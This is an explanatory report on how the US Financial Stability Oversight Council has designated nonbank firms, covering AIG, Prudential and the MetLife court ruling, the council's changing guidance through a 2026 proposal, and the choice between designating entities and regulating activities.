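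AIG had about $1 trillion of assets in 2007 and did most of its shrinking before FSOC designated it, as it sold businesses to repay the government. After the designation, it sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage insurance companies. Gelzinis (2017) argued in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* that AIG was still not fundamentally different from the company FSOC had designated.

The vote to release AIG was 6–3 with the SEC chair recused, exactly two-thirds of those who took part. Martin Gruenberg, the head of the FDIC, objected that nothing had materially changed since 2013. Melvin Watt, who had taken over DeMarco's agency, wanted FSOC to assess AIG under the activities ground before releasing it, Banking and Finance Law Daily (2017) reported. Richard Cordray, the head of the consumer finance agency, also opposed the release. Of the three members who voted on AIG both times, Gruenberg and Cordray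 wanted to keep the designation and Woodall wanted to end it. Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had appointed to lead the Federal Reserve, also voted for release, so President Trump's appointees did not decide the matter alone.

Prudential is the clearest case of the council changing its judgement. In December 2015, FSOC's staff recommended keeping the company's designation, and the council agreed. Less than three years later, a council with a new Treasury secretary and several other new members released Prudential, although it was larger than in 2012. Rising markets had increased the value of investments it held for customers, so its growth does not prove that it had become more dangerous. Lofchie reports in *FSOC Rescinds SIFI Determination from Prudential Financial* that the company had argued FSOC's original analysis of withdrawals and forced sales was flawed. The council that released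 Prudential must have been far less worried about withdrawals and forced sales than its predecessor.

AIG and Prudential are a poor test of whether designation makes companies shrink. The Federal Reserve never finished its capital rules for designated insurers, so the two companies did not face the main cost of staying large. Even the prospect of such rules had some effect. In January 2016 MetLife announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, saying that higher capital requirements could put it at a disadvantage. It completed the separation in 2017, after it had won in court, so it must have had other reasons too.

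GE Capital could also remove the danger more easily than a life insurer can. It could sell its loans and stop issuing commercial paper, whereas a life insurer cannot easily get out of promises that last for decades. For AIG and Prudential, removing the designation depended more on who sat on the council.

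## Why did a court strike down MetLife's designation?

On 30 March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, cancelled MetLife's designation. She ruled that FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost the company. She did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger the financial system. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

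### What the judge could review

A company that sues over its designation can argue only that FSOC's decision was arbitrary and capricious. The judge must either dismiss the case or rescind the designation. Collyer (2016) explained in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that this review is narrow. A court must uphold a decision that has a rational basis, even if the judge would have decided differently.

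The agency still has to consider the relevant factors and explain its reasoning. Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, an agency may change a published policy only if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better.

Suppose a city publishes a rule that its engineers will inspect a bridge's foundations before the city closes it. If the city closes a bridge without inspecting the foundations and denies having promised to, a judge can overturn the closure without finding that the bridge is safe.

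People on both sides of the MetLife case sometimes overlooked this distinction. Jacob Lew, the Treasury secretary, complained that Collyer had overturned FSOC's conclusion about MetLife. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2016) correctly replied that she had made no finding on whether MetLife was systemically important.

### Whether FSOC could designate MetLife at all

The court rejected MetLife's first argument, that the law did not cover it. FSOC can designate a company only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85% of its assets are related to them. MetLife argued that foreign insurance did not count, because the legal definition refers to insuring people "in any State". More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were foreign, so on this reading it would have failed both tests.

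Collyer found that MetLife had raised some of its arguments too late and that they were wrong anyway. In 2000, when MetLife wanted the Federal Reserve to register it as a financial holding company, it certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were financial, including an insurer in Uruguay. Collyer also pointed out that assets only have to be "related to" financial activities, a broad phrase. If MetLife had won this point, a large insurer could have escaped designation by expanding abroad.

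### Did FSOC have to ask how likely distress was?

The first ground for cancelling the designation concerned the guidance that FSOC had issued with its 2012 rule. Collyer's argument runs as follows:

1. An agency that departs from its published policy must acknowledge the change and justify it.
2. In its guidance, FSOC said it would use three of its six categories (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) to assess a company's vulnerability to distress. It would use the other three to assess the effects of that distress.
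3. When it designated MetLife, FSOC assumed that the company was in distress and used all six categories to assess the effects.
4. FSOC denied that it had changed its policy, so it gave no reasons for the change.

She concluded that the designation was arbitrary and capricious.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) disputed the second step. It said that FSOC had never promised to estimate the likelihood of distress. Leverage, for example, also affects how many assets a company must sell once it is in trouble, so a vulnerability category can also be relevant to the effects of distress. FSOC had examined all three vulnerability categories and found that only one of MetLife's peers had a higher total leverage ratio. It had also designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential without estimating how likely they were to fail. The brief argued that, in any case, courts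 should defer to an agency's reading of its own guidance.

Part of Collyer's reading is open to doubt. She relied on a sentence in which FSOC described highly leveraged, lightly regulated companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable" to distress. FSOC could say which companies are more vulnerable without committing itself to estimating how likely any of them is to fail.

The judge had a stronger case for holding that vulnerability had to mean something different from effects, because otherwise FSOC would have had no reason to divide its categories into two groups. MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) added that FSOC had told state regulators it would assess the company's vulnerability. FSOC could probably have kept that promise with a few pages of qualitative judgement, since it had already collected the evidence.

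Whether FSOC should have made the promise is a separate question. The government argued that Congress wanted FSOC to assume distress, because another part of the Dodd-Frank Act refers to risks companies may pose "in the event of" their distress or failure. It also cited 2009 testimony by Donald Kohn, then the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, that AIG had failed to protect itself against a very unlikely event.

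A company that is unlikely to fail can still pose a greater expected harm than one that is more likely to fail. Suppose one company has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost the economy $1 trillion. Another has a 1-in-100 chance, but its failure would cost $10 billion. The expected yearly harm is $1 billion from the first company and $100 million from the second. But the two would be equal if the first company's true chance of failure were 1 in 10,000, and nobody can reliably tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for a company that has never failed.

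MetLife replied that regulators assess weakness all the time. In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve sets out a hypothetical recession using 28 variables, such as unemployment and interest rates, and calculates how banks would fare. The tests show whether a company would survive the recession, without estimating how likely it is. FSOC could have run a similar test on MetLife without predicting the next crisis. But the test would have been little help in judging how MetLife would fare in a shock that nobody had thought to test, like the one that brought down AIG.

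By contrast, the law professor Robert Weber argued in *The FSOC's Designation Program as a Case Study* (2019) that FSOC had added a criterion at the industry's request, which narrowed the range of companies it could designate and arguably contradicted the statute. If he is right, FSOC should have openly withdrawn its promise to apply the criterion instead of denying that it had made one.

### Did FSOC show that the losses would be severe enough?

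Collyer also held that FSOC had not applied its own definition of a threat, which required "significant damage" to the broader economy. Under the exposure channel, other firms' exposures to a company had to be large enough to materially impair those firms. FSOC had added up others' exposures to MetLife and assumed serious damage would follow. It had not estimated their losses, identified the firms that would have to cut back, or explained how this would destabilise markets.

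The treatment of collateral illustrates the problem. MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion from creditors' exposures to the company because they held collateral against that amount. FSOC refused, arguing that creditors would sell the collateral and push down prices, which could hurt other investors. Collyer answered that this was a reason to expect damage through forced sales, not through creditors' losses.

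On appeal, the government said that MetLife might default or its creditors might sell their collateral. Either could happen, but the same debt cannot cause the full harm of both. A creditor who is owed $100 million and sells collateral for $100 million may push down market prices, but loses nothing on the debt.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) put total capital markets exposures to MetLife at $183 billion, while MetLife put them at $90 billion. FSOC argued that even the lower figure was enough. That figure equalled about half a percent of US GDP and was almost double the $50 billion of assets at which a bank holding company then faced stricter standards.

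Neither comparison shows how much damage MetLife's failure would do. The $90 billion is the amount at stake, so creditors would lose $18 billion if they recovered 80% of it. The $50 billion threshold applies to a bank's total assets, not to what others would lose if it failed. MetLife had submitted evidence that no G-SIB had more than $3.2 billion at stake after adjustments for collateral and expected recoveries. It also calculated that no G-SIB or globally important insurer would lose more than 2% of its equity if MetLife became insolvent.

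The government had a better argument about indirect effects. It quoted Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, as saying that the direct losses from an AIG default understated the danger. The money market fund that set off a run in September 2008 had only a little over 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt. A small loss at one firm can therefore do great damage that the sum of creditors' expected losses would not include.

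But FSOC still had to explain why this might happen again. According to MetLife, when FSOC warned about losses at 65 money market funds, it ignored rules that the SEC had adopted four months before the designation. Those rules let funds restrict withdrawals in a crisis and stopped funds for institutional investors from promising a fixed price of one dollar.

Many academics thought Collyer had asked for the impossible. Barr, Metzger and Jackson (2016) represented 23 professors who argued in *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation as Amici Curiae* that requiring FSOC to quantify losses misunderstood the task Congress had given it. Past failures offer little help with such estimates, because the largest US insurers to fail had less than $15 billion of assets, while MetLife had $816 billion in June 2013. MetLife replied that Collyer had demanded meaningful analysis,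 not precision. But she did not say how detailed the analysis had to be, and a judge who took her list of omissions literally could set a standard that no regulator would meet.

Collyer's criticism is also less convincing for forced sales than for exposures. FSOC had simulated sales of MetLife's assets and concluded that they could disrupt important markets. MetLife objected that the simulation assumed assets would be sold in random order, whereas a real company would start with those that were easiest to sell. A study MetLife had commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman made that more realistic assumption and found no serious disruption. Collyer did not discuss this central factual dispute.

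Weber traces the difficulty to FSOC's framework, which did not require FSOC to state its predictions about how a company might disrupt the financial system. Any company it designated could therefore ask why FSOC had assumed one scenario rather than another.

### Did FSOC have to consider the cost?

The court based its remaining ground on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a Supreme Court case about power stations. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate their emissions only if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had decided that it was without considering the cost, which it estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to consider cost when making that decision.

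Collyer applied the decision to FSOC in four steps:

1. Under *Michigan*, an agency that has to decide what is "appropriate" must normally consider cost.
2. After listing ten specific factors, the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it "deems appropriate".
3. Cost is related to risk, because billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more vulnerable to distress.
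4. FSOC refused to consider cost at all.

She concluded that the designation was arbitrary and capricious for this reason too.

The second step is weak because "appropriate" describes the regulation itself in the Clean Air Act, but in the Dodd-Frank Act it describes the additional factors, which Congress left FSOC to choose. None of the ten listed factors mentions the cost of designation, although other provisions of the law explicitly require regulators to weigh costs. Collyer replied that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about the Clean Air Act.

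Better Markets (2016) argued in its brief that compliance costs were not "risk-related". The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Brief Amici Curiae of Current and Former Members of Congress* (2016) also argued that FSOC had been right to leave cost out. Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, after whom the act is named, supported FSOC on appeal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Mercury MetLife and Mountaintop Removal* criticised *Michigan* for giving judges a new rule of interpretation biased against regulation, and called the MetLife ruling the biggest case so far to apply it.

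The third step supports only part of the conclusion, because it covers costs that would weaken MetLife but not costs to its customers or lower returns for its shareholders. Yet Collyer faulted FSOC for leaving it "impossible to know" whether designation did more harm than good, a question that would require a much wider comparison. She also relied on the guidance to show that "risk" included MetLife's own risk of distress. If an appeals court had rejected her reading of the guidance, her argument about cost would have lost much of its support.

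Higher costs do not necessarily make a company weaker, either. An insurer that has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money may earn a lower return on that money, but it can absorb larger losses. FSOC could have made this argument, but as Collyer noted, it never responded to MetLife's claim that designation could make the company more vulnerable.

MetLife's supporters defended a narrower version of the court's holding. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that FSOC had to ask whether designating MetLife could itself undermine stability, even if it had no duty to do a formal cost-benefit analysis. MetLife took the same position. Its chief executive had told FSOC that the company was considering breaking itself up if designated.

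This version is easier to defend, because an agency that ignores the effects of its decision cannot know whether it is achieving its purpose. But it would not necessarily have helped MetLife. FSOC later released GE Capital because it had sold much of its business, so FSOC might have counted a break-up of MetLife as a benefit.

The government also argued that there was little cost to weigh yet, because the Federal Reserve had not written its capital rules for designated insurers. It published its first proposals in June 2016, after the ruling. Collyer's answer is the most persuasive part of her reasoning on cost. FSOC had assumed that designation would bring benefits that depended on the same unwritten rules. FSOC had also declared cost irrelevant, rather than saying it would consider cost later, and a court can judge an agency only on the reasons it gave at the time.

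### How the case ended

Collyer at first released only a two-page order. Her opinion remained sealed until 7 April 2016, Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported, and the government appealed the next day. Bernanke and Paul Volcker, another former Federal Reserve chairman, filed a brief supporting FSOC. Academics were divided, and the Yale law professor Jonathan Macey was among those who backed MetLife in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation* (2016).

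The appeals court scheduled oral argument for 24 October 2016, according to the cover of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Reply Brief for Appellant* (2016). It had still not ruled when the Council, by then under the Trump administration, and MetLife asked it to dismiss the appeal. Their *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018), dated 18 January, requested dismissal "with prejudice", which meant that the government could not revive the appeal.

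A 2017 appeals court decision with the same name, 865 F.3d 661, which lawyers sometimes cite, concerned only access to documents. Better Markets had asked Collyer to unseal records from the case, and she refused. The appeals court reversed her and sent the matter back, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The docket on PacerMonitor shows that Judge Merrick Garland wrote the opinion, dated 1 August 2017.

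Collyer left several of MetLife's other complaints undecided. The company said FSOC had wrongly dismissed the powers of state insurance regulators and had refused to consider regulating risky activities across the industry instead of designating single companies. It also argued that the process was unfair because the same officials had investigated the company, built the case against it and made the final decision, and because they had not shown it the full record.

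The ruling ended MetLife's designation, but as a district court decision it does not bind other judges, even in the same court. FSOC could still designate MetLife again after a new review. It could avoid the two holdings about its guidance by following the guidance or openly changing it. Neither step would avoid the holding on cost, because Collyer based it on the statute. Only a court or Congress could settle whether she had read the statute correctly.

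Later Supreme Court decisions have weakened some of the government's arguments. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limited deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to their readings of ambiguous statutes. FSOC could still argue that the statute's words "deems appropriate" give it discretion directly. Any company it designates can sue in Washington, where another judge could adopt or reject Collyer's reasoning.

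## How has the United States changed its test for nonbanks since the MetLife ruling?

FSOC has rewritten its guidance on designating nonbanks twice since the MetLife ruling, and in March 2026 it proposed to rewrite it again. The 2019 version made designation harder, the 2023 version removed the main new hurdles, and the 2026 proposal would bring them back and add to them. FSOC has not designated any company since MetLife. Section 113 has stayed the same, but the guidance has changed with the administration, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell observes.

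### The three versions

FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2019) replaced the guidance that had contributed to the council's loss in the MetLife case. It dropped the six categories behind Collyer's ruling on vulnerability. It also dropped the numerical screen, which had confused companies, so the old stages 2 and 3 became stages 1 and 2.

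The biggest change was that FSOC would first look for risky products and practices across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do activities come first? | Yes | No, FSOC can use any of its powers first | Yes, and FSOC can ask a regulator for a written plan |
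| Does FSOC assess the likelihood of distress? | Yes | No | Yes, but it need not find distress likely |
| Must benefits justify costs? | Yes | No | Yes, counting effects on growth and economic security |
| Stages of review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance to fix the problem before designation | FSOC tells the company early about the risks it sees | The company can meet staff and submit information early | FSOC also suggests remedies and generally expects results within 180 days |
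| What counts as a threat to stability? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

### Why FSOC changed its mind

In 2019 FSOC argued that designating one company could distort competition with its rivals, and that existing regulators knew the companies and their products better. Under a new administration, FSOC objected in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) that the 2019 approach made it wait for other regulators to act. They might never act, since FSOC's recommendations to them are not binding.

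The 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) returns to the 2019 approach. It would also let FSOC notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask for a detailed plan by a set date. FSOC acknowledges that the proposal's main drawback is that it could delay action on a threat that designation would address more effectively.

The 2023 council dropped the likelihood test partly because assessing a company's chance of distress could start a run. The 2026 proposal partly addresses this concern by having FSOC study what could cause distress, such as heavy borrowing, rather than try to show that distress is reasonably likely. FSOC would use the findings to judge how much good designation would do. That is sensible in principle, because supervising a company that will almost certainly never fail achieves little. But FSOC publishes its reasons when it designates a company, so creditors could read about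 the company's weaknesses just as the designation drew their attention to it.

The 2023 council pointed out that Congress had not listed costs among the factors to consider, and argued that crises are too unpredictable for useful estimates. The present council considers cost-benefit analysis part of careful decision-making. Jonathan Gould, who regulates national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, called it legally necessary at the March meeting, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026). He had worked for MetLife during its designation. Collyer's ruling supports his view, so a company designated under the 2023 guidance could have brought the same cost challenge that MetLife won.

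The definition of a threat has also changed repeatedly. The 2023 council thought requiring "severe" damage was too restrictive for a body that Congress had told to respond to emerging threats. Under the 2026 proposal, a risk of "significant" damage to the economy would justify asking other regulators to act, but only a threat of "severe" damage would justify designation. FSOC gives no figures for either word, so companies and courts would have little basis for distinguishing them.

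FSOC describes the proposed guidance as non-binding but accepts that it would have to acknowledge and explain any departure, citing the Supreme Court decision that Collyer had applied against it. Each extra step FSOC promises is therefore another possible ground for a lawsuit.

### Growth and economic security

The newest part of the 2026 proposal would add obstacles to economic growth and economic security to FSOC's list of vulnerabilities, next to familiar ones such as leverage and reliance on short-term funding. FSOC defines economic security as the country's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets". It reasons that growth is the strongest foundation for financial stability, so rules that hold back growth can put stability at risk.

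This is partly true, because borrowers repay their debts more easily when the economy is growing. But a credit boom can raise growth for years before it ends in a crisis, as the American mortgage boom did before 2007. FSOC does not explain how it would judge a rule that slowed growth now but made a crisis less likely later.

FSOC would count growth on both sides of its cost-benefit analysis. Growth saved by a milder crisis would be a benefit of designation, and growth lost to more expensive credit would be a cost. In practice the costs may carry more weight, because companies can report higher borrowing costs every year, whereas nobody can observe a crisis that did not happen.

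FSOC also proposes to add asset valuations to its list of vulnerabilities and to remove "destabilizing activities", a category from 2023 that it considers circular.

### How a private credit manager would fare

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds, rather than banks, make directly to companies. A hypothetical manager runs funds that own $200 billion of these loans. Banks have lent the funds $100 billion, and investors such as life insurers have supplied the rest.

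Luke Pettit, a Treasury official, told FSOC in March 2026 that private credit would hurt banks only in a large shock. He said that private credit loans equal about 45% of the borrower's value, and that banks finance about half of that. For a borrower worth $100 million, the fund would have lent $45 million, of which $22.5 million came from a bank, so the borrower's value would have to fall by more than three-quarters before the bank lost money. Pettit added that the exact amount banks have lent to private credit is unknown.

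The manager's funds could still do damage without causing the banks any losses. Suppose the loans lose 20% of their value. The funds then hold $160 billion of loans and still owe the banks $100 billion, so their debt rises from 50% to 62.5% of assets. If the banks insist on 50%, the funds have to sell $40 billion of loans to repay debt, leaving them with $120 billion of loans and $60 billion of debt. Few buyers are ready to take such loans quickly, and the funds would probably stop making new ones. Companies that depended on them would need another lender.

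Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would first have turned to existing regulators to address the risk. The SEC supervises fund managers, and bank regulators could restrict what banks lend to the funds. FSOC expected to consider designation only in rare cases, such as when no regulator had authority over the risky activity, so this manager would probably never have reached stage 1.

Under the 2023 guidance, FSOC can open a review immediately. It has to decide whether the manager's distress could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support the economy. The answer depends largely on how fast other lenders would step in. FSOC does not have to estimate the chance of distress or the cost of designation. But the manager can make a good case that its insolvency would not necessarily force its funds to sell anything, since it earns fees and may have little debt of its own. FSOC might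 do better to use the untried activities ground in section 113.

Under the 2026 proposal, FSOC would again start with the regulators. If they did not solve the problem, FSOC would begin stage 1 and suggest remedies, such as less bank borrowing by the funds. If the manager made the changes within about 180 days, the review would probably end there, which would be a good outcome because it would remove the danger without a designation. If the manager did not make them, FSOC would move to stage 2 and eventually have to weigh costs against benefits.

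Suppose the failure would cost the economy $300 billion, and designation would make it 30% less likely but cost the manager and its borrowers $1.2 billion a year.

| Yearly chance of failure without designation | Yearly benefit of designation ($bn) | Yearly cost ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.2 | No designation |
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 | Designation |

The decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 2%, and no one could tell which is right for a kind of company with so short a history. FSOC suggests measuring the benefits with tools such as SRISK, but SRISK requires a share price. The manager may be listed on a stock exchange, but many of the funds that borrow are not.

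Another difficulty is that the estimated cost of designation would tend to be highest for companies that are hard to replace, whose failure would also do the most harm. FSOC expects designation to have little effect on borrowers if the company has many competitors, and possibly a large effect if it has few. A careful analysis would count avoiding the harm from a failure as a benefit, but that harm is harder to estimate than the cost.

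If the manager got into trouble suddenly, the ordinary process would be far too slow, but FSOC could still use its emergency power under section 113, which the proposal does not change.

### The comments and the state of the proposal

FSOC's members voted unanimously to publish the proposal on 25 March 2026. The law firm Debevoise concluded in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation.

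In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, praised the proposal as more transparent and better tailored. The institute also wants the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require the council to consider alternatives before designating a company. A later council could not remove that requirement by rewriting its guidance.

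The public had until 14 May to comment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed its letter that day. In its *Comment to FSOC*, the consumer group Public Citizen joined Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club in opposing the proposal because it would make risky companies harder to designate. FSOC is unlikely to dispute that effect, since its staff told the March meeting that they meant to set the bar "very high". FSOC and the three groups disagree about whether other regulators will act when FSOC asks them to.

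Treasury staff presented the comments to FSOC on 15 July, and the council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) shows that the council did not vote on a final version at its 29 September meeting. The 2023 guidance stays in force until FSOC adopts a replacement.

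### Twelve years without a designation

The last nonbank FSOC designated under section 113 was MetLife, in December 2014. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted that more than a decade had passed without another designation, and the official accounts of the July and September 2026 meetings record none.

A July 2026 audit showed that FSOC had made little use of its power to designate nonbanks. A committee of staff from FSOC's member agencies supports its work on designations, and the committee's charter requires it to meet every quarter. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators, found that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024. FSOC explained that it had not identified or selected any company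 for designation.

The auditors accepted this because two other committees met regularly to monitor risks. The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. But under the 2023 guidance, senior officials can also ask the committee for an initial analysis of a company before any formal review. The missed meetings suggest that no official made such a request.

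The auditors drew no conclusion about whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because FSOC was about to change it. The guidance had also been in force for only the last six months of the period they audited, so they could not have learned much about it.

The lack of designations may mean that the power works as a deterrent, and that companies avoid risks that would attract FSOC's attention. FSOC keeps the names of companies under review secret, so outsiders would not see a company change course under pressure. But if FSOC selected no company for review in those years, it was not using formal reviews to apply pressure. The threat of designation is also weak now. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, said at the March meeting that designation had never been the right tool, and Travis Hill, who chairs the FDIC, doubted that rules designed for large banks would suit other businesses.

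The 2019 hurdles better explain the lack of designations in the years when they applied, but FSOC removed them in January 2024 and still designated nobody. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the new guidance had been in force for about a year when the administration changed, and in 2012–13 FSOC had needed 15 months to get from its first rule to its first designations. It may also be that no company deserved designation in those years, so the lack of designations does not prove that FSOC missed a threat.

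FSOC's power to designate nonbanks is best described as unused, and its guidance only partly explains why. A designation takes more than a year of work and seven votes, and may then face a lawsuit. FSOC has also changed its guidance, or proposed to, every three or four years since 2019, so a company under review can hope that the council's membership will change before its case is settled, as happened with MetLife.

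## Should insurers and asset managers be designated, or their risky activities regulated?

FSOC's guidance has alternated between designating companies and asking other regulators to control risky activities. International regulators, facing the same choice, designated nine global insurers in 2013 but abandoned the list within a decade. Their plan to designate large investment funds and asset managers never got past consultation. The crises of 2008 and 2020 suggest that regulators need both approaches. If they only regulate activities one at a time, they cannot see how a single company's risks add up, and if they only designate companies, they miss smaller firms that get into trouble together.

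### The two arguments

Entity-based regulation places duties on named companies. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Distress happens to companies. Securities lending cannot go bankrupt, but a company that lends securities can.
2. The same activity does more harm in a large company with heavy debts than in a small one with few.
3. Only a company can have capital to absorb losses or a plan for its own wind-down.

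Regulators should therefore find the companies whose distress would do the most harm and require more of them.

Activities-based regulation places duties on a practice, whoever carries it out. Its supporters argue that:

1. If regulators burden one company, its business can move to rivals they have not named.
2. Many small firms doing the same thing can do as much harm as one large firm.
3. Naming a few companies distorts competition, either by raising their costs or by convincing lenders that the government will rescue them.

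Regulators should therefore write rules for the practice and apply them to everyone.

### AIG in 2008

Two activities drained AIG's cash in 2008. Its life insurers had lent out securities in exchange for cash and put most of that cash into mortgage securities. This lending peaked at more than $75 billion in 2007. A separate subsidiary had sold credit default swaps on roughly $80 billion of securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. As mortgage securities fell in price, both the securities borrowers and the swap buyers demanded cash from AIG.

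The best reason for entity-based regulation is that somebody has to look at the whole company. A company with $25 billion of cash might face demands at short notice for $20 billion from its securities borrowers and another $20 billion from its derivatives counterparties. A regulator who checked either activity alone would find enough cash, but if both groups asked at once, the company would be $15 billion short. At AIG, rules for each activity could have missed this combined danger. State regulators oversaw its insurers, while a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was responsible for the group.

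Securities lending is another case where the company mattered more than the activity. Other life insurers, including MetLife, ran similar programmes in 2008 and did not need a rescue like AIG's.

The swaps give more support to regulating activities. Specialist bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA had sold similar protection and also suffered heavy losses, but their contracts generally did not require them to post collateral, so they faced no sudden demand for cash. The contract terms therefore mattered as well as the seller's size. The Dodd-Frank Act later made central clearing and collateral compulsory for many swaps, whoever trades them. If AIG had needed to post collateral from the start, it could not have sold so much protection so cheaply.

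### Money market funds in 2008 and 2020

A money market fund buys short-term debt and lets investors withdraw their money on any day. The fund that lost money on Lehman's debt in September 2008 had about $62 billion of assets, less than 2% of the industry. But investors withdrew around $300 billion from similar funds within days, and stopped only after the Treasury guaranteed their money. Designating the largest funds would have done little good, because investors were pulling out of a whole type of fund. If the extra rules had driven investors out of the designated funds, they could have moved to others that were just as fragile.

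The need for capital requirements also looks like a weaker argument for designating entities here, because a regulator can require capital from everyone in a line of business without designating anyone. In 2012, for example, FSOC proposed that the SEC reform all money market funds, and one option was a capital buffer of up to 3% for each fund.

But rules for an activity depend on a regulator that is willing to write them and able to write them well. The SEC's chair dropped an earlier plan in August 2012 for lack of votes, and the commission adopted its main reforms only in 2014, six years after the run. One of them allowed a fund to charge a fee or block withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors pulled out before their funds reached that threshold. Prime funds open to institutions lost about $100 billion in two weeks, around 30% of their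 assets, and the Federal Reserve had to step in again. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the 30% threshold and the fees and blocks on withdrawals.

A badly designed rule for an activity gives every firm it covers the same weakness, whereas a mistake in designating one company mainly affects that company and its customers.

### The nine global insurers

In July 2013 the FSB named nine global systemically important insurers: Allianz, AIG, Generali, Aviva, Axa, MetLife, Ping An, Prudential Financial of the United States and the unrelated Prudential plc of Britain. According to the FSB's *Global systemically important insurers (G-SIIs) and the policy measures* (2013), they would face closer supervision of the whole group, resolution planning and, from January 2019, extra capital requirements. The FSB put off its decision on reinsurers, which insure other insurers, and never added any to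 the list.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets standards for insurance regulators, wrote the scoring method for insurers. It adapted the Basel Committee's approach but dropped its equal weights. The IAIS (2013) believed that traditional insurance was unlikely to cause or amplify a crisis, so it gave 45% of the score to "non-traditional" and non-insurance business, such as selling credit default swaps or promising minimum returns on investment products. Interconnectedness counted for 40%, and size, global activity and substitutability for 5% each.

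The weights could decide which company ranked higher, as these two invented insurers show:

| Category | Weight | Large traditional insurer | Smaller insurer with risky sidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% | 800 | 200 |
| Global activity | 5% | 800 | 200 |
| Substitutability | 5% | 400 | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | 40% | 200 | 600 |
| Non-traditional business | 45% | 100 | 700 |
| Score with the IAIS weights | | 225 | 580 |
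| Score with equal weights | | 460 | 360 |

The list named companies, but what they did largely determined who was on it.

Insurers still thought the IAIS's proposed method was too much like the one for banks. The industry's global federation, GFIA, complained in *Insufficient recognition of insurance specificities in G-SII proposal* (2013) that insurers' assets and liabilities are very different from banks'. The European federation, Insurance Europe, argued in *Comments on IAIS proposed methodology for identifying systemically risky insurers* that size, global activity and reinsurance make an insurer more stable and should not count against it. This is a good argument that such insurers are less likely to fail, since an insurer that covers houses in forty countries can survive a hurricane in one. But the score was supposed to measure the harm a failure would cause, which diversification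 does not reduce.

ThinkAdvisor's *FSB to name global systemically important insurers in July* (2013) reported that about 50 companies, 14 of them American, had supplied data to the FSB, which said they could not contest a designation. MetLife was put on the global list 17 months before FSOC designated it under a US law that let it challenge the decision in court.

The IAIS also had trouble defining non-traditional insurance. Its 2016 revision dropped the concept and looked at the features of individual products instead, according to Mondaq's *International insurance body announces new standards for identifying globally important insurers*. For instance, a policy that customers can cash in at short notice without a penalty exposes the insurer to a run, even if the policy is classified as traditional.

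### Why the list ended

The FSB published no new list of insurers in 2017. It kept the existing measures for those on the 2016 list while the IAIS worked on an activities-based approach, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial Stability Board Issues Statement on Global Systemically Important Insurers*. The FSB (2019) suspended the list from the start of 2020, and the extra capital requirement for listed insurers never took effect. The FSB (2022) discontinued the list but kept the option of reinstating it after a review in 2025.

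The reasons appear in the IAIS's 2018 consultation paper, *Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk in the Insurance Sector*. The list covered only the damage from one insurer's failure, but solvent insurers can also spread a shock by reacting to it in the same way. If a hundred insurers each own $20 billion of corporate bonds and a wave of downgrades leads each to sell 5%, they put $100 billion of bonds on the market, even though none has failed or would have scored highly. The IAIS also objected to a "binary approach" that applied the additional measures to a few insurers and none to the rest.

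The industry welcomed the change. The IIF (2019) said an activities-based approach was a more effective way to stop insurers' risks from spreading and avoided the flaws of designation. Insurers also had an interest in avoiding extra capital requirements, but the objection about collective behaviour holds regardless of who benefits.

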